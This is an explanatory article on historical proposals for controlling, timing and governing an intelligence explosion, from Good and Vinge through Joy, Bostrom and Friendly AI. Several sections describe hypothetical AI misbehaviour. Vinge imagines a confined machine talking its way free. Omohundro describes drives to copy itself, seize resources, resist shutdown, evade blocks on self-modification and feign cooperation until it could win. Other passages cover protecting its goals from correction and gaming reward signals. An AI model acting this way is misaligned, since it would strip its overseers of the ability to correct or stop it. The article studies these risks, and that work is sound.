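# Proposals for managing an intelligence explosion: control, timing and governance

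## What an intelligence explosion is, and why people proposed to manage it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid growth in machine intelligence, in which machines design better machines, which then do the same. The idea dates from the first years of electronic computing. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) lists this passage among the early statements of the danger. From the 1960s to the 2010s, a small group of mathematicians, philosophers, economists and AI researchers asked what anyone could do about such a process. Some wanted to prevent it, and others wanted to slow it down or to settle in advance what goals the machines would have and who would give them orders. They worked on this decades ahead because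 they expected an explosion to be fast, and if it outpaced the ability of governments and laboratories to react, any arrangement for it would have to exist before it started.

Recursive self-improvement is the process at the centre of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors and the improved systems continue the work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that humans do. Superintelligence goes well beyond AGI. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The technological singularity is the point after which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable, though many writers use the term for the intelligence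 explosion itself.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It may be fast or slow, and local (inside one project) or global (across the whole economy). Speed matters because it determines how much people can correct during takeoff. The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates a slow takeoff with a fifty-year period in which some humans are still cleverer than the machines and can keep testing the machines' programming and building institutions for cooperation. A takeoff of a few weeks would not leave time for this.

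### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked beside Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by declaring that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. His case for the explosion takes up a single paragraph and has four steps:

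1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design still better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

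Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Later writers have often left out this condition when they quote him.

The third step is sounder than it may look. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that human engineers can design, and it is far better at design than they are, then it can design something better than itself. That establishes one improvement, but an explosion also requires each successor to be a better designer than the machine that designed it, by enough to keep the chain going, and it requires the improvements to come quickly. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his paragraph contains no argument for either point.

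Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor bargain, but thought it fairly probable that the same engineers could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He had used this reasoning three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he supposed that the hard part was to reach the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that cost. Its builders could then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more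 economical machine.

The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, by adding new equipment until it became unrecognizable.

Good had less to say about control. The docility condition is nearly circular, because people need the machine's advice to control it but can trust that advice only if the machine is already well disposed towards them. Good (1959) had been more direct in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He named utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible outcomes, and held that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In the 1962 essay, he wrote that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations,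 because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. He called this a possible route to world government, though he seems to have been at least half joking.

In 1998, Good wrote a biographical note for an award ceremony, which the documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good now suspected that the word "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

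### Solomonoff's arithmetic

The machine learning theorist Ray Solomonoff tried to estimate how fast an intelligence explosion would proceed, which Good had not done. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets out a series of milestones, beginning with the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that started the modern field. At the fifth milestone, a machine solves problems about as well as a human in fields such as mathematics and science. At the sixth, machines together have the capacity of the whole computer science community, and at the seventh they have many times that capacity.

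The explosion happens in the last interval. Solomonoff estimated that the work of computer scientists doubled the computing power a dollar buys about every four years. If there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling should take two years. As computing became cheaper, the same money would buy still more artificial scientists.

A simplified version, which is not Solomonoff's own, assumes that machines do all the research, that the first doubling of their power takes four years, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before it. The doublings then take 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 years in total. After seven years, three doublings have made the machines eight times as powerful. The tenth doubling, which brings them to 1,024 times their original power, comes less than three days before the end of the eighth year, and mathematically, infinitely many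 more fit into the time that remains.

Solomonoff's model is continuous, and it includes money. He wrote *c* for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, and set both to 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first, the community grows in proportion to the money spent and to what the money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers, and Solomonoff chose A = 0.1733 so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years. Together they give

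dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The growth of the community now depends on the square of its size, so its size reaches infinity at a finite date, which never happens with exponential growth. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), that date is about four and a half years away. With R = 0.1 it is eleven years away, and with R = 0.01 about twenty-one and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore delays the date by only about seventeen years, which suggests that limiting budgets would not be enough to manage the process.

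He took the middle figure as his forecast. Hardware with the power of one human brain cost perhaps ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to 100 million dollars, and at ten million dollars a year the remaining wait would be eleven years. He allowed anything from one to fifty years for the theory of general problem solving that he also thought necessary.

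All of this assumes that A is constant, so a given amount of research always yields the same percentage improvement, however advanced the technology already is. In the simple series, this means that every doubling needs the same amount of research, so twice the research capacity completes it in half the time. With diminishing returns, each doubling would need more research than the last. The table keeps the first doubling at four years and varies only how much more research each doubling needs than the one before.

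| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Successive doublings, in years | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, … | 8 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 4, 3, 2.25, 1.69, … | 16 years |
| Twice as much | 4, 4, 4, 4, … | No end date; steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 4, 6, 9, 13.5, … | No end date; each doubling takes longer |

If the difficulty of further improvement doubles whenever research capacity doubles, the two cancel and the explosion becomes steady growth. If the difficulty triples with each doubling of capacity, progress slows even though the machines are still improving themselves. Whether recursive self-improvement leads to an explosion therefore depends on how fast difficulty rises relative to research capacity, which was not part of the 1965 argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky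 later framed the subject as a problem about the returns on reinvested cognitive work.

Early writers made guesses about that number. In 1962 Good raised the possibility that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as firms and countries can when they grow too large, but he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for very long. Solomonoff, by contrast, argued in an afterthought to his paper that a machine with many times the capacity of one scientist would do better than the same number of separate scientists, because its parts would share everything they knew instead of relying on the narrow channel of speech.

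He did not believe in the infinity, noting that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. The steady fall in computing costs had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered. He assumed instead a research community a hundred times as large as the human one, and even that worried him. The previous century had brought relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers, among much else, and he asked his readers to imagine all of it arriving in a single year.

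He suggested that the machines themselves help people cope by explaining each new technology in terms people could follow. If they could not explain it, mankind "would be foolish indeed" to use it. He also wanted them to forecast the results of social policies, but saw a control problem because publishing some predictions makes them come true. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, one with many injuries and one with none, the machine would need ethical guidelines for choosing between them, or a human would have to decide which to publish.

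### Vinge's singularity

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium. The paper (Vinge, 1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, while he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can imagine possibilities and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected superhuman minds to bring a similar break with the past, after which human ways of predicting the future would fail.

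He saw four routes. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on its steady progress.

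Vinge allowed that an intelligence explosion might be impossible. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines, and some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume. If those researchers were right, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude too weak. In that case, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design of ever more complex machines.

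But he argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage. A law against such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He thought competition would also favour dangerous machines over safe ones, because built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines. He didn't trust confinement either, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would in time come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

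Vinge's argument rests on incentives, and he cited no real bans to support it. The only ban he mentioned comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. His argument is strongest against a ban in a single country. It is weaker against a ban that all competitors accept and where they can verify each other's compliance, and he did not discuss whether they could establish one.

He thought prevention was hopeless, so he looked for ways to influence the starting conditions. He did not ask for cuts to AI research, but he wanted people to take intelligence amplification more seriously. This approach raises human ability through computers, networks and interfaces instead of creating a separate mind. He thought it was probably much easier than pure AI, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans. It would also let people take part in the change, and the best outcome he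 could imagine was for humans to become their own successors. Many of the projects he suggested were modest. They included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better software for group work, and artificial limbs with connections between nerve and silicon.

Vinge did not claim that amplification was safe, either. He had hoped to find clearly safer approaches, but wrote that he was sure only that the amplification proposals deserved consideration. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced person.

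### Three questions, and the people who took them up

Good, Solomonoff and Vinge left later writers three questions: how to keep control of the machines, when to let the explosion happen, and who should direct it. Good addressed control through his docility condition and his wish to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1965 he wanted the machine early, while Vinge doubted that anyone could choose the timing. Anyone who wants to wait has to explain how to make rivals wait too and how to use the time. Good proposed that the United Nations direct the explosion, which would otherwise be directed by whoever finishes first unless there were some similar plan.

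The answers constrain one another. A project that needs five more years to make its machine safe can take that time only if no competitor is about to overtake it. A world authority strong enough to guarantee that time would hold enormous power, and somebody would have to control the authority.

A small circle of people worked on these questions. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Robin Hanson, an economist, applied growth theory to machine labour, and his debate with Yudkowsky, which began in late 2008, fills a long book. Good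 had published in the series *Advances in Computers*, Solomonoff in *Human Systems Management*, and Vinge in conference proceedings and the *Whole Earth Review*. Later authors published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and edited volumes from Springer, where Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) discussed how likely an explosion was and what it would bring. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Brundage (2015), reviewing it for *Futures*, found it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

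## Not building it: Bill Joy's relinquishment and the selective alternatives

The most direct way to manage an intelligence explosion is to refuse to build the machines that could start one. Vinge dismissed this idea in 1993 because he expected competition to drive someone to build them anyway. Bill Joy (2000), co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed it in *Wired* magazine. His article, *Why the future doesn't need us*, asked people to give up dangerous lines of work in genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He called this relinquishment. Most of his critics accepted that the dangers were real but disagreed with him about how much to relinquish.

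### Joy's argument

Joy traced his worry to autumn 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of such machines as science fiction, but progress in molecular electronics then persuaded him that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, enough for the intelligent robots Kurzweil predicted. He thought it would be a small step from there to robots that make evolved copies of themselves.

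Joy saw two differences between these technologies and twentieth-century weapons. An engineered organism or a robot can copy itself and get out of control, while a bomb explodes only once. The new technologies would also need little except knowledge, unlike nuclear weapons, which take rare materials and closely guarded information. He expected individuals and small groups to gain destructive power that only states had held before, and he called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

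Kurzweil later estimated the speed of the worst case, in which microscopic robots turn living matter into copies of themselves. Life on Earth contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and one such robot might contain 10⁶, so 10³⁹ robots would use up all the carbon. A single robot would reach that number in 130 doublings (2¹³⁰ is about 10³⁹), which would take roughly three and a half hours at a hundred seconds per doubling. Kurzweil thought the real process would take weeks because such small machines cannot travel fast, but one accident would be enough to start it.

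Joy was less precise about intelligent machines. He had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and he thought engineers overestimate their ability to design things. He also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", in which people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until people are so dependent on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. Machines could gain control this way without an intelligence explosion. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

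Joy considered two ways to avoid relinquishment. People could leave Earth, but he thought their problems would probably follow them. They could also build defences, such as the "immune system" of protective nanorobots that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, but Joy feared that such a system might attack the living world it was meant to protect. The option left was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

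Joy's precedent for giving up a technology was biological weapons, which the United States abandoned unilaterally and without preconditions. These weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to copy, so Americans concluded that they would be safer not developing them. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy saw the atomic bomb as a warning, because its builders carried on after the defeat of Germany had removed their original reason for building it. He thought they did so mostly out of momentum.

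Joy wanted to enforce relinquishment through inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He admitted that these measures would reduce privacy and commercial secrecy. He also observed that inspection gets harder as forbidden work looks more like legitimate work, and that companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary markets. He did not list the research that should stop.

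### Kurzweil's narrower bans

Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy the same year in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that the development of these technologies was inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave a fuller reply. He agreed with Joy that people should give some things up, and thought the main issue was how much. Kaczynski wanted to renounce modern technology altogether, and others wanted to drop entire fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", which forbids particular dangerous designs and leaves the rest of the field open.

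He thought a broad ban would delay cures for disease and keep people poor. He also thought it would be nearly impossible to carry out, because thousands of teams are moving toward nanotechnology by making ordinary products smaller each year, and a government can't cancel that work as it could a single project. Only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop them all, and some research would still continue in secret. The ban would deny the tools to the people who normally build defences, but not to those willing to break the law.

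Kurzweil took his main example of selective relinquishment from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded. Its guidelines forbid artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers can also leave the copying instructions out of the machine, so that it must get them from a secure central server. Kurzweil wanted exceptions for space probes and for the defensive immune system that Joy distrusted. He replied that human immune systems also sometimes attack the body, but nobody would choose to live without one.

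Kurzweil cited computer viruses, which an almost unregulated industry had reduced to a nuisance, as evidence that defences can keep up with threats. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers learned to stop viruses by trial and error as thousands of them spread, and Kurzweil himself wrote that this approach will not do for dangers that could end humanity.

Kurzweil acknowledged that fine-grained relinquishment has little to offer for AI. The central server works because the nanorobots are not intelligent enough to get round it, but an intelligent machine would find a way. He saw no absolute protection against superhuman AI. His best hope, which he conceded was vague, was an open market in which AI develops in small steps. Buyers would have to accept each step, so the machines would come to reflect the values of the society around them.

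Other critics rejected relinquishment more completely. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, noted that states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that would turn into a dystopia once someone tried to enforce it. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. In excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. He argued that if people cannot settle that in hindsight, they cannot judge new inventions in advance. His argument is a good reason to distrust long lists of forbidden technologies, but it has less force against a ban on something that might kill everyone, because that decision doesn't require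 weighing many small benefits and harms.

### Bostrom's order of arrival

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with a large market, at least while many states act independently and surveillance is limited. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer works well enough even if a few people break it, but a single violation of a ban on nanorobots that replicate in the wild could end humanity. Bostrom thought people had more influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines should come before engineered diseases, and defences against nanorobots should come before many countries can build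 the robots.

Differential development needs no permanent ban, but in an emergency it could require a coalition as powerful as any inspectorate under Joy's relinquishment. Bostrom imagined a case in which a laboratory has just built a general-purpose nanotechnology machine and dangerous replicators are much easier to make than defences against them. He wanted states to limit the uses of such machines temporarily and to monitor compliance. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he accepted force, even a preemptive strike.

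Joy wanted to stop the work that leads to intelligent machines, while Bostrom in 2002 wanted superintelligence to be developed early. Bostrom reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually. He also thought a superintelligence could help them survive the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Bostrom's preference for early superintelligence holds only if delay would not make the machine much safer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction if it comes before superintelligence and none if it comes after, while superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk whenever it comes. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, if nanotechnology comes first, and 70 per cent if superintelligence does. But if researchers could use the delay to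 cut the risk from superintelligence to 10 per cent, the chance with nanotechnology first would rise to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, and waiting would be slightly better.

### McGinnis's subsidy

John McGinnis, a law professor, concluded in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that no workable legal rules for relinquishment existed. He argued that if the United States stopped alone, hostile states would have more reason to continue. A global treaty would face worse problems than nuclear disarmament, because a bomb requires substantial infrastructure and can be built in only a few ways, while AI can be developed in many ways and a researcher can work on it "in a garage".

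He was equally sceptical of Joy's oath. Many scientists would refuse it because they do not share Joy's forecasts. Governments would not let their own scientists keep it, and private companies would pay them well to break it. Even a sincere scientist could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous machines.

The argument that a ban would fail because someone could build advanced AI in a garage has become weaker since 2010. Companies now train the most capable AI systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars, which inspectors could find. Inspectors would still have trouble telling what the computers were doing, and a small group with little equipment may still discover a better method.

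Instead of a ban, McGinnis wanted the government to fund friendly AI, a term he took from the Singularity Institute and used for AI with human-like abilities that will not decide on its own to harm people. He thought many fears came from imagining machines as human. Evolution made animals put their own welfare first, he argued, but a machine with a different origin need not do so. It might be indifferent to people, but he considered indifference much easier to correct than malice, since programmers could make the machine give weight to human values. This was optimistic, since much of the later work on AI safety is about how hard this programming is.

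He modelled the funding on grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advance AI and include safeguards. He thought a prize would not work because the government could not define a friendly AI clearly enough to pick a winner. The programme would start small and grow if it succeeded. He hoped that friendly AI would keep a lead and help guard against other kinds. But small grants are unlikely to change the plans of well-funded companies. Because the grants also pay for progress in AI, they could shorten the time available for making it safe.

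### One research project under four policies

Suppose a laboratory wants to build a program that rewrites its own learning methods, tests each new version and keeps the best. None of the four writers set rules for this case, so the table applies their general principles to it.

| Policy | What the laboratory may do | Who enforces it | What a defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment (Joy) | Nothing that could lead to machines able to replace people | International inspectors, and scientists who report violations | The whole field, with its commercial and military value |
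| Fine-grained relinquishment (Kurzweil) | Most of the work, perhaps only on isolated computers | Professional bodies and regulators | Speed, by skipping the precautions |
| Differential development (Bostrom) | The work itself, though funders might pay for methods of control first | Funders and governments; in an emergency, a coalition of states | A powerful system before others have defences against it |
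| Subsidy (McGinnis) | Anything, with a grant if the project includes safeguards | Nobody; review panels can only refuse money | The time and money that safeguards would have cost |

The narrower policies require society to give up less, but Joy's remark about inspection counts against them. An inspector can tell whether a laboratory is doing AI research at all, but would find it much harder to tell whether a program that tunes its own settings, as many ordinary programs do, is modifying itself in a forbidden way. A broad ban is easier to check, but everyone who obeys it gives up more, which also increases what a cheater can gain.

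### Would rivals carry on?

The main objection to any such ban is that if one country stops, its rivals will continue. But a great power does sometimes stop first. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. He could do this without trusting the Soviet Union because the United States already had nuclear weapons and had little to gain from inventing a cheap weapon that poorer enemies could copy.

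The Biological Weapons Convention made such weapons disreputable, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty had no inspection system, and talks to add one collapsed in 2001, a year after Joy had counted the work on inspection as a head start for his own proposal.

AI is a harder case because it has an enormous civilian market, as Joy recognised, so a country that gives it up loses far more than a weapon. The gains from cheating also depend on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. A cheater might come to dominate everyone else if its makers can control it, but otherwise the cheater would bring disaster on itself as well as its rivals. A government that believed control was impossible would therefore have a reason to stop even if others continued.

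Human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that later generations can inherit, is a closer match in one way, because it is a civilian science with possible medical uses. Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The prohibition survived, partly because one violation did not endanger the world and the benefits of editing take years to appear. By Bostrom's test, germline editing belongs with the ozone chemicals, where an imperfect ban is good enough. But even one violation of an AI ban would be too many if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

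Kurzweil preferred a smaller precedent. In the 1970s biologists paused gene-splicing for ten months, until they met at Asilomar in California, agreed on containment rules and banned certain experiments. They gave up much less than Joy proposed, because they could resume most work in their field after the pause.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, revived the idea of a ban in an open letter with a one-sentence demand. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be kept safe and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". A note on the context uses "superintelligence" in much the same sense as Bostrom and welcomes the health and prosperity that other AI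 tools may bring, so the demand is much narrower than Joy's.

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities at the launch. The Future of Life Institute had over 15,000 signatures by that evening and 134,015 by June 2026. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

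The demand does not specify whose consensus or approval would count. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, reports that the institute's press release cited a poll as showing that Americans do not want superintelligence. A poll in one country can show that support is missing there, but it could hardly establish buy-in for a technology that affects everyone.

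The safety condition may be even harder to meet. The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, thought it unclear whether anyone could guarantee in advance that such machines would be stable and obedient. If nobody can, a temporary prohibition becomes permanent. Bess would have welcomed an indefinite postponement, but he saw little in history to suggest that people would manage one. The institute's own record supports his doubt. In March 2023 it circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley did not heed, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

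Unlike Joy's proposal, the one-sentence demand of 2025 does not specify how a ban would be enforced, which probably made it easier for people as far apart as Bannon and Rice to sign. To bind rival countries, governments would have to turn it into a treaty. Inspectors could not wait until a machine was finished to see whether it outperformed all humans, so the treaty would have to forbid something they can observe earlier, such as very large training runs or some kinds of research on self-modifying AI.

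## Giving it the right goals first: Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

A ban on superintelligence fails if one capable group breaks it. In his early work, Yudkowsky looked for a plan that could succeed even if only one group carried it out. If the first machine to improve itself pulls far ahead of every competitor, an assumption Hanson later disputed, its goals will determine what happens to everyone else. The task is then to build that machine first and give it goals that are good for humans and stay the same while it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky called such a machine a Friendly AI.

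Yudkowsky did not always think an AI's goals needed special work. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalled believing at sixteen that he only had to create a powerful self-improving process and let it run. He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He then wrote a book-length answer, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which described the design features a benevolent machine would need and the ways its psychology might differ from a human's.

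Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the strategy is the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in 2008. In a draft, he divided the possible failures into two loose groups (Yudkowsky, 2006). In a technical failure, the programmers misunderstand their own code, and it does something they did not expect. In a philosophical failure, they build the wrong thing, so the machine would help nobody even if it worked perfectly.

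### Would a machine keep its goals?

People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful machine could rewrite its code and remove any goal its makers had given it. He replied that being able to change a goal does not give a machine a reason to change it. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the example of a book-loving machine that someone tries to turn into a book burner. Suppose the machine expects to save 1,000 books if it keeps its goal and to burn 1,000 if it accepts the change. It refuses because it judges the choice by its current goal, under which refusing scores +1,000 and accepting scores −1,000. If its goal were changed, it would count the burning as a success.

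Accidents are harder to rule out. Suppose an upgrade would let the machine save 5,000 books, but with probability *p* a programming error turns it into an equally efficient book burner. By its present goal the upgrade is worth

5,000(1 − p) − 5,000p = 5,000(1 − 2p),

which is more than 1,000 whenever *p* is below 0.4. A machine that values its goal may therefore still gamble with it. The risk also builds up over repeated rewrites. If each one has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, the goal survives a hundred of them with a probability of only about 37 per cent. At one chance in a million per rewrite, the figure is 99.99 per cent.

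Yudkowsky thought mathematical proof might make the risk small enough. The makers of a chip with 155 million transistors cannot repair it after they sell it, so they prove the design correct in advance. An engineer chooses the intermediate steps, a program fills in the formal proof between them, and a simple checker verifies every line. A formal proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. A machine that could invent new designs and check them this way might stay stable through many rewrites. He offered this only as one possibility and did not work it out. Programmers would still have the large job of writing the specification, because a proof can only show that new code meets it.

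### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008) developed an argument he had first made in a more mathematical paper. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argued that, unless its designers were very careful, it would break into other machines to copy itself, take resources without regard for people's safety, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off. It would do these things without being programmed to, simply because it had a goal.

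Omohundro (2009) gave the reasons in *AGI-08 Talk*. A robot built to win games can't win any more once it is switched off, so staying on serves its goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, energy and matter. Better algorithms help for all of the future, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself. It also has a reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in a circle and end up no better off.

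Preserving the goal is another of these drives, though Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A machine's goal might be to have a different goal. It might delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and that it never expects to use. Or it might give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its enemies to make its threats believable. He credited the third case to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk.

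He doubted that designers could simply prevent self-improvement. If they blocked access to the machine's code, it would treat the block as a problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build other machines to do the improved thinking. He thought it better to accept that such systems would improve themselves and to make sure they behaved well when they did.

Omohundro's conclusions apply only to certain machines. A robot's model of the world has to include its own off switch, and its goal has to cover what happens after someone switches it off. An ordinary chess program meets neither condition because it only looks for the best move on the board. A machine that has a reason to resist may still not resist. If a robot predicted that it would lose a fight with its owners, it would do better to cooperate until its chances improved, so its good behaviour would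 prove little.

A machine that maximises a fixed goal will not let anyone tamper with that goal, and it has the same reason to protect a bad goal as a good one. Yudkowsky saw this early on, so he wanted a goal that people could correct and a machine that would keep the goal correctable whenever it rewrote itself.

### Why he did not write a list of rules

The obvious goals go wrong in odd ways. If a machine's makers reward it by pressing a button, it might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its reward. If they train it to make people smile, it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

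The smiling machine example was a criticism of Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognise human happiness and adopt it as their basic value. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one type of neural network. He had also changed his design by then. According to a note in Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a shortened reprint of the 2008 chapter, the later version had people correct the machine's idea of happiness by expressing agreement. This deals with the smiley faces, but a machine much cleverer than its teachers might find ways to manufacture their agreement.

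Yudkowsky thought moral principles were no safer. He pictured human values as a sum of many parts, for example U₁ + U₂ + U₃ + ... + U₂₄₅. A programmer who wrote ten commandments would at best copy the first ten parts. The machine would give the other 235 no weight and would sacrifice any of them for a slight gain in the ten. It might keep people from all harm by taking away their liberty.

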